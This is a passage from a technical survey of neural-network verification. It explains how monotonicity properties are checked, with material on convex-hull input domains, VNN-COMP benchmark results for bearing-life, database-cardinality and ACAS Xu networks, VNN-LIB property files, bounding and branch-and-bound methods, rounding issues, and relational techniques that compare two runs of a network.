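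Liu proposes to approximate the domain by the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In two dimensions it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of data points p₁ to pₙ:

> x = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, where no λ is negative and they sum to 1.

Liu notes that leading verifiers support such a domain natively. Star sets can do so because the hull is already a star, with the data points as basis vectors, zero as the center, and the conditions on the weights as linear constraints. This representation needs one variable for each data point, unless the engineer first removes the points inside the hull, so a large dataset could require a lot of computation.

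The reduction can be large. For example, if the outermost data points (vibration, temperature) are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.4), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.6), their hull fills one tenth of the unit square and excludes the corner with high vibration and low temperature. Liu reports that case studies on industrial-size aerospace networks show the approach is effective.

However, the hull also removes some of the comparisons that monotonicity is supposed to cover. The property compares inputs that differ in only one indicator, and correlated data contain few such pairs. From a point where vibration and temperature are both 0.5, vibration can rise to 1 in the box but only to about 0.58 in the hull. If the data lay exactly on a line along which both readings rise, no two points would differ in vibration alone, so every network would satisfy the property, including one whose predicted life rose along the line.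 An engineer who uses the hull may need to restate the requirement so that correlated indicators rise together.

The hull also contains averages of dissimilar windows, such as one from climb and one from cruise, which may not correspond to any real flight condition. It excludes any future reading more extreme than those in the data, and a bearing close to failure may well produce one. A proof on the hull gives no assurance for such readings, so the system needs some way to detect inputs outside the hull. Cofer includes monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during operation among the tools for trustworthy machine learning.

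## The bearing-life networks as a public benchmark, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Collins entered its three bearing-life networks in the verification competition, and they were still part of it in 2026. The published results show how many properties each tool decided and how long it took, which the abstract of the two-step study does not report.

### What the benchmark contains

Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. The 2026 benchmark has 62 instances built from three networks and 41 property files, so some files apply to more than one network. Ladner and colleagues report that the networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The time limits average 348 seconds.

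A script from Collins generates three kinds of property. Two are defined around randomly chosen test points: monotonicity properties, with shifts of 5% to 20%, and robustness properties, with disturbances of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 inputs. The third kind, the "if-then" property, has no test point and requires the predicted life to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges, which can be wide.

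According to Müller and colleagues, between 2 and 200 inputs vary in a query. Robustness queries vary at most 16 inputs, so the largest queries must be for monotonicity or if-then properties. The result tables number the instances without stating their kind, so all the counts for this benchmark mix the three kinds and don't show a success rate for monotonicity alone.

### A monotonicity property as a file

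The original benchmark uses VNN-LIB 1.0, a small subset of SMT-LIB, which is a language for logical constraints. A file declares the network's inputs and outputs as variables and lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. In an example much smaller than a real Collins file, the network takes three vibration readings, X_0 to X_2, and one temperature, X_3. At the test window the readings are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.30, and the network predicts 120 hours. Each vibration reading may rise by up to 0.10.

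```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.50))  (assert (<= X_0 0.60))
(assert (>= X_1 0.52))  (assert (<= X_1 0.62))
(assert (>= X_2 0.54))  (assert (<= X_2 0.64))
(assert (>= X_3 0.30))  (assert (<= X_3 0.30))

(assert (>= Y_0 120.01))
```

The first four lines of conditions describe the range, with the temperature fixed at a single value. The last line describes the violation, in which predicted life rises although vibration does not fall. If no input meets all the conditions, the answer is "unsat" and the property is valid.

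The threshold is 120.01 rather than 120 because the network's output for the test window is itself 120. With a threshold of 120, the test window would meet every condition, and the answer would be "sat" for every network, monotonic or not. A strict inequality would solve this in principle, but some tools cannot parse one. The 0.01-hour margin weakens the guarantee slightly, since a proof now shows only that predicted life never rises by 0.01 hours or more.

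The file for a robustness or if-then property differs from the monotonicity file mainly in its last line. Predicted life can leave a permitted range at either end, so the file has to list "too low" and "too high" as alternatives, and a verifier must rule out both. The monotonicity file needs only an upper bound on the output.

### How α,β-CROWN decides a query

α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, won the competition in 2022, 2025 and 2026. It combines a fast way of computing bounds with branch and bound. The function from the previous section on which the star set failed shows each part at work:

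> L(w) = 1 − ReLU(w) + ReLU(w − 1), for wear w between −1 and 2.

Predicted life at the test point w = −1 is 1, so the verifier has to prove that L never exceeds 1. The property holds, but the star set's upper bound of 4/3 was too loose to prove it.

α,β-CROWN encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit whose input s lies between l and u, the upper line is the same as in the star set, u(s − l)/(u − l). The lower line is a·s, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until a linear function of the inputs alone bounds the output. The maximum of that function over a box is easy to compute.

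In L the first unit has a minus sign, so an upper bound on L needs the lower line of that unit and the upper line of the second. The second unit's input, w − 1, lies between −2 and 1, which makes its upper line (w + 1)/3. Together these give

> L(w) ≤ 1 − a·w + (w + 1)/3 = 4/3 + (1/3 − a)·w.

**Optimised slopes.** Every choice of a gives a correct bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. With a = 0 the right-hand side reaches 2 at w = 2, and with a = 1 it reaches 2 at w = −1. With a = 1/3 the term in w vanishes and the bound is 4/3 everywhere. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, for the bounds on hidden layers as well as the final one. The "α" in its name refers to these slopes. Here the best slope matches the star set's result without solving a linear program, but 4/3 is still too high.

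When the verifier splits on a neuron, it considers "on" and "off" as separate cases, which removes the looseness from that neuron. Splitting on both neurons of L gives four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Predicted life | Condition on w | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | w ≤ 0 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 − w | 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 | w ≥ 1 | 0 |
| off | on | w | w ≤ 0 and w ≥ 1 | no such w |

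The predicted life is at most 1 in every case, so the property is valid. The verifier must use the conditions in the fourth column, because without them the expression 1 − w in the second row reaches 2 over the whole range from −1 to 2. α,β-CROWN includes a condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound. In the second row w is never negative, so 1 − w + β·w is still an upper bound for any β of zero or more, and setting β = 1 makes it equal 1 for every w. In the last row the same method can lower the bound without limit, which proves that the case is empty. The tool optimises β together with the slopes, so every case remains a short calculation that a graphics processor can run alongside many others.

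The alternative to splitting on neurons is to split on inputs, which here means cutting the range of w. One cut at 0 is enough for L, as the previous section showed, so splitting on inputs works better on this tiny problem. It scales badly with the number of free inputs, for the same reason as Clavière's regions. Accordingly, PyRAT, the abstract-interpretation tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs in small problems and on ReLUs in larger networks.

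Both kinds of splitting can still produce far too many cases, so much recent work aims to reduce the number. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out some combinations the loose enclosure allows but the network cannot produce. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a further addition, Clip-and-Verify, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It discards the parts of a case that the verifier has already proved safe and tightens the hidden-layer bounds on the rest. Its developers report that it reduced problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

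**MILP for small networks.** On smaller networks α,β-CROWN can give the whole query to a MILP solver. Each undecided unit with input s and output r gets a switch z that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

> r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ u·z, r ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

The constraints force r to be 0 when z = 0 and to equal s when z = 1. They also contain the numbers l and u. If these are further apart than necessary, the solver's own relaxation is loose and the search takes longer, so α,β-CROWN first computes l and u with its optimised linear bounds.

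### SuperSimple and NNV

SuperSimple, a two-stage baseline from 2026, uses the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but stops before splitting. On L, it would find no counterexample, reach the bound of 4/3 with optimised slopes, and return "unknown".

Like SuperSimple, NNV first searches for counterexamples, but it simulates a fixed number of samples instead of following the gradient. Searching first reverses the order of the original Collins study. If no sample violates the property, NNV computes a deliberately coarse over-approximation, which is quick and often good enough. It then tries a tighter one and finally, where the network allows it, computes the exact set of outputs. Each stage takes longer than the one before and runs only if the previous one failed. The exact stage makes NNV a complete verifier for networks such as these.

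Simulation and gradient search have different strengths. On 200 queries about image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset, where each input has 3,072 numbers, SuperSimple found 33 violations and no proofs, while NNV found 12 violations and 93 proofs. NNV also includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the competition's tables count all "unsat" results the same way.

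### Verdicts and times in 2022

Six tools have results for the bearing-life networks in 2022. In the table, a wrong answer is one that the organisers penalised.

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 16 | 45 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 45 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| PeregriNN | 14 | 42 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 1 | 42 | 15 |

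Sixteen of the 62 properties were true and 46 were false. The leading tools handled the true ones easily, and nnenum, a star-set verifier from Stony Brook University, proved each of them in under a second. A few violations were harder to find, and how quickly a search succeeds depends a good deal on where it starts. MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool from ETH Zurich, needed 203 seconds to find a counterexample that α,β-CROWN found in about a hundredth of a second. MN-BaB also missed a counterexample that four other tools found within four seconds and PeregriNN found in 24.

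The times also show that the methods scale differently. The three groups of instances appear to correspond to the three networks in order of size. Proofs by PeregriNN, which alternates linear programs with decisions about individual ReLUs, took about 14 seconds in the first group, 35 in the second and 125 in the third, where it also left two true properties undecided. α,β-CROWN's proofs took between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds in all three groups.

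CGDTest is a testing tool that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, so it cannot prove that a property holds. Twelve of its 15 penalties were for reporting violations of properties that were true, and the other three were for declaring false properties valid.

### Verdicts and times in 2026

Four years later, seven tools decided all 62 instances. The typical times in the following table are medians, in seconds, over 23 of the instances, 16 of which ended in a proof and 7 in a counterexample. They exclude start-up, which adds 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 8.2 for NNV.

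| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Typical proof | Typical counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 17 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| PyRAT | 45 | 17 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nnenum | 45 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| n2v | 45 | 17 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| NNV | 45 | 17 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 17 | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 0.4 | none found |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 994 | 5.5 |

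SobolBox's single "unsat" is correct but not a proof, and it took 994 seconds. On the same instance, CORA took 20 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for its other proofs, and nnenum took 2.5 seconds instead of about half a second. Both tools probably had to refine their first over-approximation because it failed on this instance. On the other instances, the near-constant times suggest that one pass of bounding was enough, with little or no splitting.

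The balance of verdicts has reversed since 2022, from 16 true and 46 false properties to 45 true and 17 false. Neither competition report explains why. A new random seed gives new test points, but a swing this large suggests that the mix of properties or the width of their ranges also changed. The reversal does not show whether the networks improved, and comparing the two years' results does not show how much faster the tools have become on the same problems.

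The 2026 results show that the better verifiers can now easily handle local properties of this kind on networks of this size. All seven tools finish in seconds, although the rules allow minutes. Some of that speed comes from preparation. The NNV team, for example, chooses its sequence of methods for each benchmark, and an engineer with a new network would have to choose without years of earlier results as a guide. But NeuralSAT's developers say that they do no tuning, and their tool also decided every instance.

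### How much splitting adds

SuperSimple is missing from the 2026 results for the bearing-life networks, although its developer submitted it for every benchmark. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a table if it timed out on every instance, but they do not discuss SuperSimple's absence. Only results on other networks can therefore show its value as a baseline.

Comparing SuperSimple directly with α,β-CROWN would overstate the benefit of splitting, because α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes, a MILP option and years of engineering. Bright, the unfinished verifier from the University of Kent, is a useful intermediate comparison. It uses the same family of linear bounds as SuperSimple and adds branch and bound, with a MILP solver for some cases. The numbers below show how many properties each tool proved on six of the benchmarks for which all three have results.

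| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Bright | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 14 | 59 | 59 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 54 | 133 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 161 | 278 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 58 | 96 |
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 120 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 0 | 89 | 127 |
| Total | 377 | 737 | 960 |

Bright proves about twice as many properties as SuperSimple, and α,β-CROWN about two and a half times as many. The three verifiers find almost the same number of violations (787, 792 and 796). Splitting thus turns unknown verdicts into valid ones, while a short gradient search already finds nearly all the violations found by any of the three.

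Only SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so hardware accounts for part of the gap in these totals. The CIFAR-100 total is zero largely because the benchmark excludes every image that plain linear bounds could verify. By contrast, bounding alone settles nearly all the malware classifier instances.

ReluSplitter comes closest to a controlled experiment. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs. The function is the same, so the same property still holds, but the first bounds are looser. SuperSimple proves 28 of the 96 true properties in this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN proves all 96. A property is hard to prove when many ReLUs are undecided on its range, and their number is only loosely related to what the network computes. For a bearing-life network, a 5% shift should leave fewer ReLUs undecided than a 20% shift, so a baseline like SuperSimple may be enough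 to prove properties with narrower shifts.

### How far to trust a verdict

The competition's scoring favours caution more than it did in 2022. The penalty for a wrong verdict has risen from 100 points to 150, and Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers dropped the bonus of one or two points per instance for the fastest tools. The organisers scale scores so that the best total on each benchmark is 100, which means the 62 bearing-life instances count as much as the 1,080 about chatbot sentences.

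When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample. In 2022, this rule penalized the wrong tool in a dispute over the bearing-life networks. CGDTest declared one property valid, and α,β-CROWN reported a violation but failed to save its counterexample to disk. α,β-CROWN lost 100 points, and CGDTest kept its credit for a proof. After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team produced the counterexample and showed that their tool had been right. No other tool had decided that instance, so without α,β-CROWN the false "valid" would have gone unnoticed.

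Under the same rule, Agate received 17 penalties on the bearing-life networks in 2026, one for each false property, and ended at minus 2,550 points. It may well have found real violations but failed to document them because of the bug in its counterexample files.

A good record in competition is only indirect evidence that a tool's proofs are correct. SuperSimple uses bounding methods that are sound in theory, but it gave 14 wrong answers in 2026, all on a single benchmark whose correct answers are known by construction. Vibecheck, which finished second overall, had no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An engineer who relies on a verifier, however it was written, would be better off with a proof that a separate and much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal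 for the competition, but tools do not yet have to supply them.

### Rounding and the deployed network

Before 2026 the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance on all the conditions in a property file. Relaxing the conditions can make a true property false, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's inputs to meet their conditions exactly and keep the tolerance of 0.0001 only for the output.

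Even this leaves a loophole for monotonicity. Suppose the last line of the example file required a predicted life strictly above 120 hours. The test window gives 120, which meets the condition to within the tolerance of 0.0001. A tool could submit that window, report a violation of a property that holds, and keep its ten points. The margin of 0.01 hours closes the loophole because it is a hundred times the tolerance.

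Rounding can also defeat a correct proof about real numbers. Consider

> h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1).

In exact arithmetic, h rises from 0 to 0.1 and then stays level, so it is monotonic, and a sound verifier will report that it is. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds x − 0.1, and the rounding is coarser for larger numbers. The computed value of h is 0.10000002 at x = 1 and 0.09999990 at x = 3, so the computed function is not monotonic.

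The drop is about one ten-millionth, too small to matter for maintenance planning, but it affects the verdict because the property as written forbids a drop of any size. Under the 2026 rules this pair could count as a full counterexample, since the organisers evaluate networks in finite precision and the computed outputs violate the property without relying on any tolerance. The pair would then overturn a proof that is correct in real arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues accept that results this close to the boundary may change with the details of the computation. Fixing the software version makes the outcome repeatable, but another processor that adds the same terms in a different order may round differently.

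Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the deployed network's predictions. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, bounds that contain the exact output of h may not contain what the aircraft's computer produces. To cover that as well, an engineer can bound the deployed network's rounding error separately and choose a margin larger than twice that bound, since both predictions in a comparison may be off. If each prediction could be wrong by 0.001 hours, a proof that the exact predicted life never rises by 0.01 hours or more would guarantee that the computed one never rises by 0.012 or more.

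## Properties that compare two runs of one network

The monotonicity properties of the bearing-life networks compare each network's output on a fixed test window with its output on other inputs. The output on the test window is known, so the verifier only has to bound one run. Global monotonicity lets both inputs vary, so the verifier has to consider two runs together. For example, a prediction that a database query will return 120 rows violates global monotonicity only if a second query that covers more of the data gets a lower prediction.

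*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) treats global monotonicity as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of the same network. An ordinary property consists of a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and each run passes or fails by itself. A hyperproperty has a set of input tuples instead. For monotonicity these are pairs, and the output condition can refer to both inputs and both outputs.

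Older verifiers accept one network, one box of inputs and one condition on the outputs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling. The slope form of monotonicity needs only one input point, but VNN-LIB cannot refer to a slope.

### Joining two copies

The usual solution is self-composition, which builds a larger network whose single run contains two runs of the original. Boetius and Leue place one small auxiliary network before the copies and another after them. For a network f whose output must not decrease as input i increases, the construction can work as follows.

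1. The free inputs are a complete input vector x and one extra number t, which has the same limits as input i.
2. The front network puts xᵢ and t in order. With r = ReLU(xᵢ − t), the smaller of the two is xᵢ − r and the larger is t + r.
3. One copy of f receives x with the smaller value in place i, and the other receives x with the larger value there.
4. The back network subtracts the first copy's output from the second's.

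The verifier must prove that this difference is zero or more for every x and t in the box. This is an ordinary query, and Boetius and Leue show that the joined network satisfies it exactly when the original network satisfies the hyperproperty. If the verifier finds a point where the difference is negative, the front network converts that point into the two inputs of a counterexample.

Their own monotonicity example uses two complete input vectors and orders them in the chosen input, but it doesn't require the other inputs to be equal. If two vectors have the same value in the chosen input, each is less than or equal to the other in that input, so their outputs would have to be equal. Only a network that ignores every other input could satisfy this. Sharing the other inputs between the two vectors, as in step 3, restores the usual meaning of monotonicity and reduces the number of free inputs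 from 2n to n + 1.

### The cost of the second copy

The two copies have the same weights, so joining them adds no parameters, but it doubles the number of ReLUs. If k ReLUs are undecided in each copy, a complete verifier may have to consider up to 2ᵏ combinations for one copy and up to 2²ᵏ for both. For k = 20, the limit rises from about a million to about a trillion.

The bounds also become looser when a verifier bounds each copy separately and then subtracts, because this ignores how the copies are related. This is why the two-copy example in the first section gave [−3, 3] for a difference that lies in [0, 1]. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, observe that most existing methods handle only single executions and are therefore imprecise on relational properties.

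As with the local properties, loose bounds are a bigger problem for verifying monotonicity than for verifying robustness. Global robustness allows two outputs to differ by a limited amount when their inputs are close. Monotonicity also covers pairs of identical inputs, whose outputs differ by exactly zero, so the error in a method's bounds has to shrink to zero as the two inputs approach each other.

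### NN4Sys: more rows for a larger query

Before a database runs a query, it estimates the query's cardinality, the number of rows it will return, to choose an efficient plan. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) includes a neural network for this task in a collection of networks that replace parts of computer systems. The network receives a query encoded as 154 numbers and outputs the estimate. Widening a query's range cannot reduce the true count, so it must not reduce the estimate either. A second network in the collection chooses the resolution of streamed video, which must not fall when download conditions improve.

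Lin and colleagues express these properties by joining two copies of the trained network into one estimator with 308 inputs. An operator in the joined network sends the first half of the inputs to one copy and the second half to the other, and the network then subtracts one copy's output from the other's to produce the final output. The parameter count stays at 103,000 for the small estimator and 25 million for the large one, while the longest path through the calculation grows by two steps.

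Their example compares two queries, q₁ and q₂, that agree in everything except the year:

> if q₁.year < 2015 < q₂.year, then y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0,

where y₁ and y₂ are the estimated counts. The rule makes sense if "year" is the latest year that a query accepts. The constant 2015 is there because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not state a linear condition that links two inputs, such as q₁.year ≤ q₂.year. Giving each copy its own range of years, one below 2015 and one above, guarantees the order without such a condition. For the same reason, the simplest way to make the remaining inputs agree is to fix them at the same numbers in both copies.

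A proof of this property covers the pair 2012 and 2018 but not 2016 and 2018, which both lie above the threshold. Covering every pair of whole years would take one query for each boundary between neighbouring years. An advantage is that the two ranges do not overlap. If the lower range ends at 2014 and the upper one begins at 2016, no pair consists of identical inputs. If the network's estimate also rises clearly over those two years, the verifier can prove the property even with somewhat loose bounds.

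Lin and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN on ten cases of each kind. The single-run properties in the table require outputs to stay within given limits.

| Network | Single-run properties | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Video resolution, small | 5.0–5.1 s | 6.8 s |
| Video resolution, medium | 6.0–6.3 s | 8.6 s |
| Video resolution, large | 6.0–6.1 s | 8.9 s |
| Cardinality, small | 12.3 s | 35.1 s |
| Cardinality, large | 150.0 s | 125.5 s |

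Monotonicity took longer in every row except the last. The averages in that row are close to the 180 seconds that Lin and colleagues recorded for each timeout, so we can infer little from them about relative difficulty. Marabou took about 1.9 seconds for the single-run properties of the small video network but could not process the other cases in the table, partly because it did not support some of the operators they use. It did handle monotonicity for much smaller networks that control internet congestion. This took 0.07 to 0.23 seconds, a little more than twice as long as single-run properties took on networks of the same sizes.

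The 2026 competition included 194 NN4Sys instances. No tool found a genuine violation, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties.

| Tool | Valid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 184 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 163 | 31 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 | 73 |
| n2v | 37 | 157 |
| NNV | 31 | 163 |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 168 |
| nnenum | 22 | 172 |

These counts cover both monotonicity and limits on prediction error, and Ladner and colleagues do not report the two separately. The benchmark comes from the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, working with Lin and another researcher at Northeastern University, so the tool's developers know these networks unusually well. Even so, the tools' results differ far more here than on the bearing-life networks, where NNV, n2v and nnenum decided every instance.

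Lin and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the properties. They retrained the networks instead of using the original ones, and they consider many of their rules desirable but not required.

They also suggest replacing a long list of other properties with monotonicity. A learned index is a network that predicts where a database stores a given key. Theirs has 150,000 separate limits on prediction error. Suppose the error is at most e positions for every stored key. If a missing key lies between two neighbouring keys at positions p and p + 1, a monotonic network must place it between p − e and p + 1 + e. One proof of monotonicity and simple checks at the stored keys would then bound the prediction for every possible key.

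### Two applications in one file

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a property file declare the same network twice and state conditions that involve both runs. After a line with the version number, a monotonicity file for a network with two inputs could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
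  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))  (assert (<= U[0,0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))  (assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))

(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The first input must be at least as high in the second run as in the first, and the second input must be the same in both. The last line describes the violation. There is no threshold such as 2015, so one file covers every ordered pair in the box.

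Roy and colleagues object that a merged model is a different artefact from the network that will run in service. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to refer to the same model file, so engineers can verify the file they deploy. The line also indicates that bounds derived for one run may apply to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve the verifier's efficiency drastically, but they do not measure the effect.

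A related declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The new format also makes the treatment of rounding explicit. Declaring the inputs and outputs as "real" instead of "float32" lets the verifier use exact arithmetic, even though the deployed network rounds.

The format only describes the problem, however. A verifier can read this file correctly and still bound the two runs separately.

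### Following the difference through the layers

Banerjee, Xu and Singh, in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, name monotonicity among the properties their method addresses. They bound the difference between the two runs at every layer, not just at the output. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the steps. At a weighted sum, the constants cancel, and the new difference is the old one multiplied by the weights. At a ReLU whose two inputs differ by Δ, where Δ may lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the outputs differ by an amount between

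> l(u − Δ)/(u − l) and u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

If Δ cannot be negative, the difference between the outputs is at least 0 and at most Δ, because a ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases and never increases faster than its input.

Consider a tiny estimator,

> c(y) = 3·ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(y − 1), for y between 0 and 2,

where y is a rescaled year. The estimate climbs from 0 to 3 at y = 1 and then more slowly to 4, so it is monotonic. Take any pair y ≤ y′ and let d be the gap between them. With separate intervals, the first unit lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], which puts each output in [−2, 6] and the difference in [−8, 8].

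Difference tracking does much better, proving the property without any splitting. The first unit is always on, so its outputs differ by exactly d, and the second unit's outputs differ by between 0 and d. The estimates therefore differ by at least 3d − 2d = d, which is never negative. This bound shrinks to zero with d, as monotonicity requires.

If y can be as low as −1, the first unit may be on or off, and we know only that its difference is between 0 and d. The lower bound becomes −2d and the proof fails. Interval bounds on the slope have the same problem, and splitting the range at y = 0 again solves it. When y and y′ are both at most 0, both units are off in both runs, so the estimates are equal. When y < 0 < y′, the estimates are still in the right order because c(y) ≤ c(0) ≤ c(y′).

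Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, instead splits into cases by whether a ReLU's input is higher in the first run or the second. On 817 global-robustness problems, it outperformed methods that split on whether a unit is on or off. SABRE is still incomplete, because knowing which run has the higher input does not determine which units are on.

The gain may be smaller for monotonicity. When only one input rises, the sign of its weight already determines the sign of the difference at each unit in the first hidden layer. Splits on differences can therefore help only in deeper layers.

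### Relational zonotopes

PyRAT uses zonotopes to keep track of how the two runs are related. A zonotope represents each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared variables, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates the advantage over intervals with the line segment x = y, where both x and y lie between 0 and 1. Intervals can only enclose the segment in the unit square, while a zonotope represents it exactly by writing both x and y as 0.5 + 0.5ε, with the same ε.

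In the estimator, the first run's input is y = 1 + ε₁ and the second run's is y′ = 1 + ε₁ + d. After any weighted sum, and after any unit that is always on, both runs contain the same multiple of ε₁, so subtraction cancels it. These terms would not cancel if the verifier gave each run its own variables.

An undecided ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive, weakens the link between the two runs. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 1, and the standard zonotope encloses its output as half the input plus ¼, with an error of up to ¼ either way. A separate new variable represents this error in each run. The two variables do not cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so the unit's outputs differ by d/2 ± ½.

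| Method | Bounds on c(y′) − c(y) | Proves monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −8 to 8 | no |
| Zonotopes with shared input variables | 2d − 1 to 2d + 1 | no |
| Difference tracking | d to 3d | yes |

Sharing the input variables removes most of the slack but leaves a constant error of 1, which makes verification fail when d is close to zero. A verifier can remove this error by also storing bounds on the difference between the two runs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining zonotopes with differences, but for global robustness.

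A zonotope also cannot represent the input set exactly, because the ordered pairs with 0 ≤ y ≤ y′ ≤ 2 form a triangle and a zonotope is always symmetric about its center. Any zonotope that covers the triangle therefore includes some pairs outside the domain. Limiting d to a short step keeps this excess small. This limit does not weaken the property, because a chain of short steps connects any two ordered inputs.

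PyRAT's developers say its "relational zonotopic domains" let it handle VNN-LIB 2.0's relations between inputs and between networks. They do not explain in the competition report how these domains treat undecided ReLUs, so it is unclear whether PyRAT would prove the estimator monotonic without splitting.

### Monotonicity in collision-avoidance networks

The 2026 competition tested such properties directly in monotonic_acasxu_2026, a set of 50 instances on 31 networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

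The benchmark belongs to the extended track, for which fewer than half of the teams had to vote. It exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, so tools could not use an older version of the file. The time limits average about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report, and they do not name the input and output that must move together.

| Tool | Valid | Invalid | Unknown |
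|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 47 | 3 |

The other eight tools have no results. SobolBox reads only the older format and NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, so neither could have had any.

All 50 properties are false, but a violation does not necessarily mean that the network gives dangerous advice, because a score can move the wrong way without changing which of the five is lowest. The benchmark mainly tested whether verifiers could read the new format and search for pairs of inputs that violate a property. A tool can refute a property by running the network on two inputs, so even PyRAT's perfect result is not evidence that its relational zonotopes give tight bounds.

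A companion benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, did require proofs. Its name matches the VNN-LIB 2.0 term for two networks with the same structure and different weights. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding violations in four. Vibecheck proved 34 and CORA 28, and both found all four violations. PyRAT proved 40 and found no violations. These proofs are better evidence for PyRAT's relational bounds than its 50 counterexamples, although less cancels between networks with different weights than between two copies of one network.

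## Aircraft braking distance: how much of the input space breaks the rule

A single counterexample refutes a monotonicity property but doesn't show how common violations are. Researchers at Airbus and the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT measured this for a network that estimates the distance an aircraft needs to stop after landing.

Aircraft makers already have physics-based models of braking that the authorities accept. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that these models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Engineers can instead train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate the larger model. An onboard system can then compare the surrogate's estimate with the runway length and warn the crew to go around (break off the landing and try again). Urban (2024), in *Abstract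 Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software*, puts runway excursions during landing at about 20% of air transport accidents.

Overestimating the braking distance may cause an unnecessary go-around, but underestimating it may lead the crew to land and overrun the runway. Violations of monotonicity are dangerous because they can produce underestimates. If the estimate falls when the brakes deteriorate or the runway gets wet, the crew may no longer be warned of an overrun, even though the risk has increased.

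Ducoffe describes a method that makes estimates more cautious by adding a constant to all predictions, but every violation of monotonicity remains because the difference between any two predictions is unchanged. Without the constant, a network with standard training underestimated the reference distance in 55% of test cases. With the constant and training adapted to it, the probability of an underestimate was guaranteed to be at most 0.04%, although the predictions became much less accurate.

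### Brake states and their order

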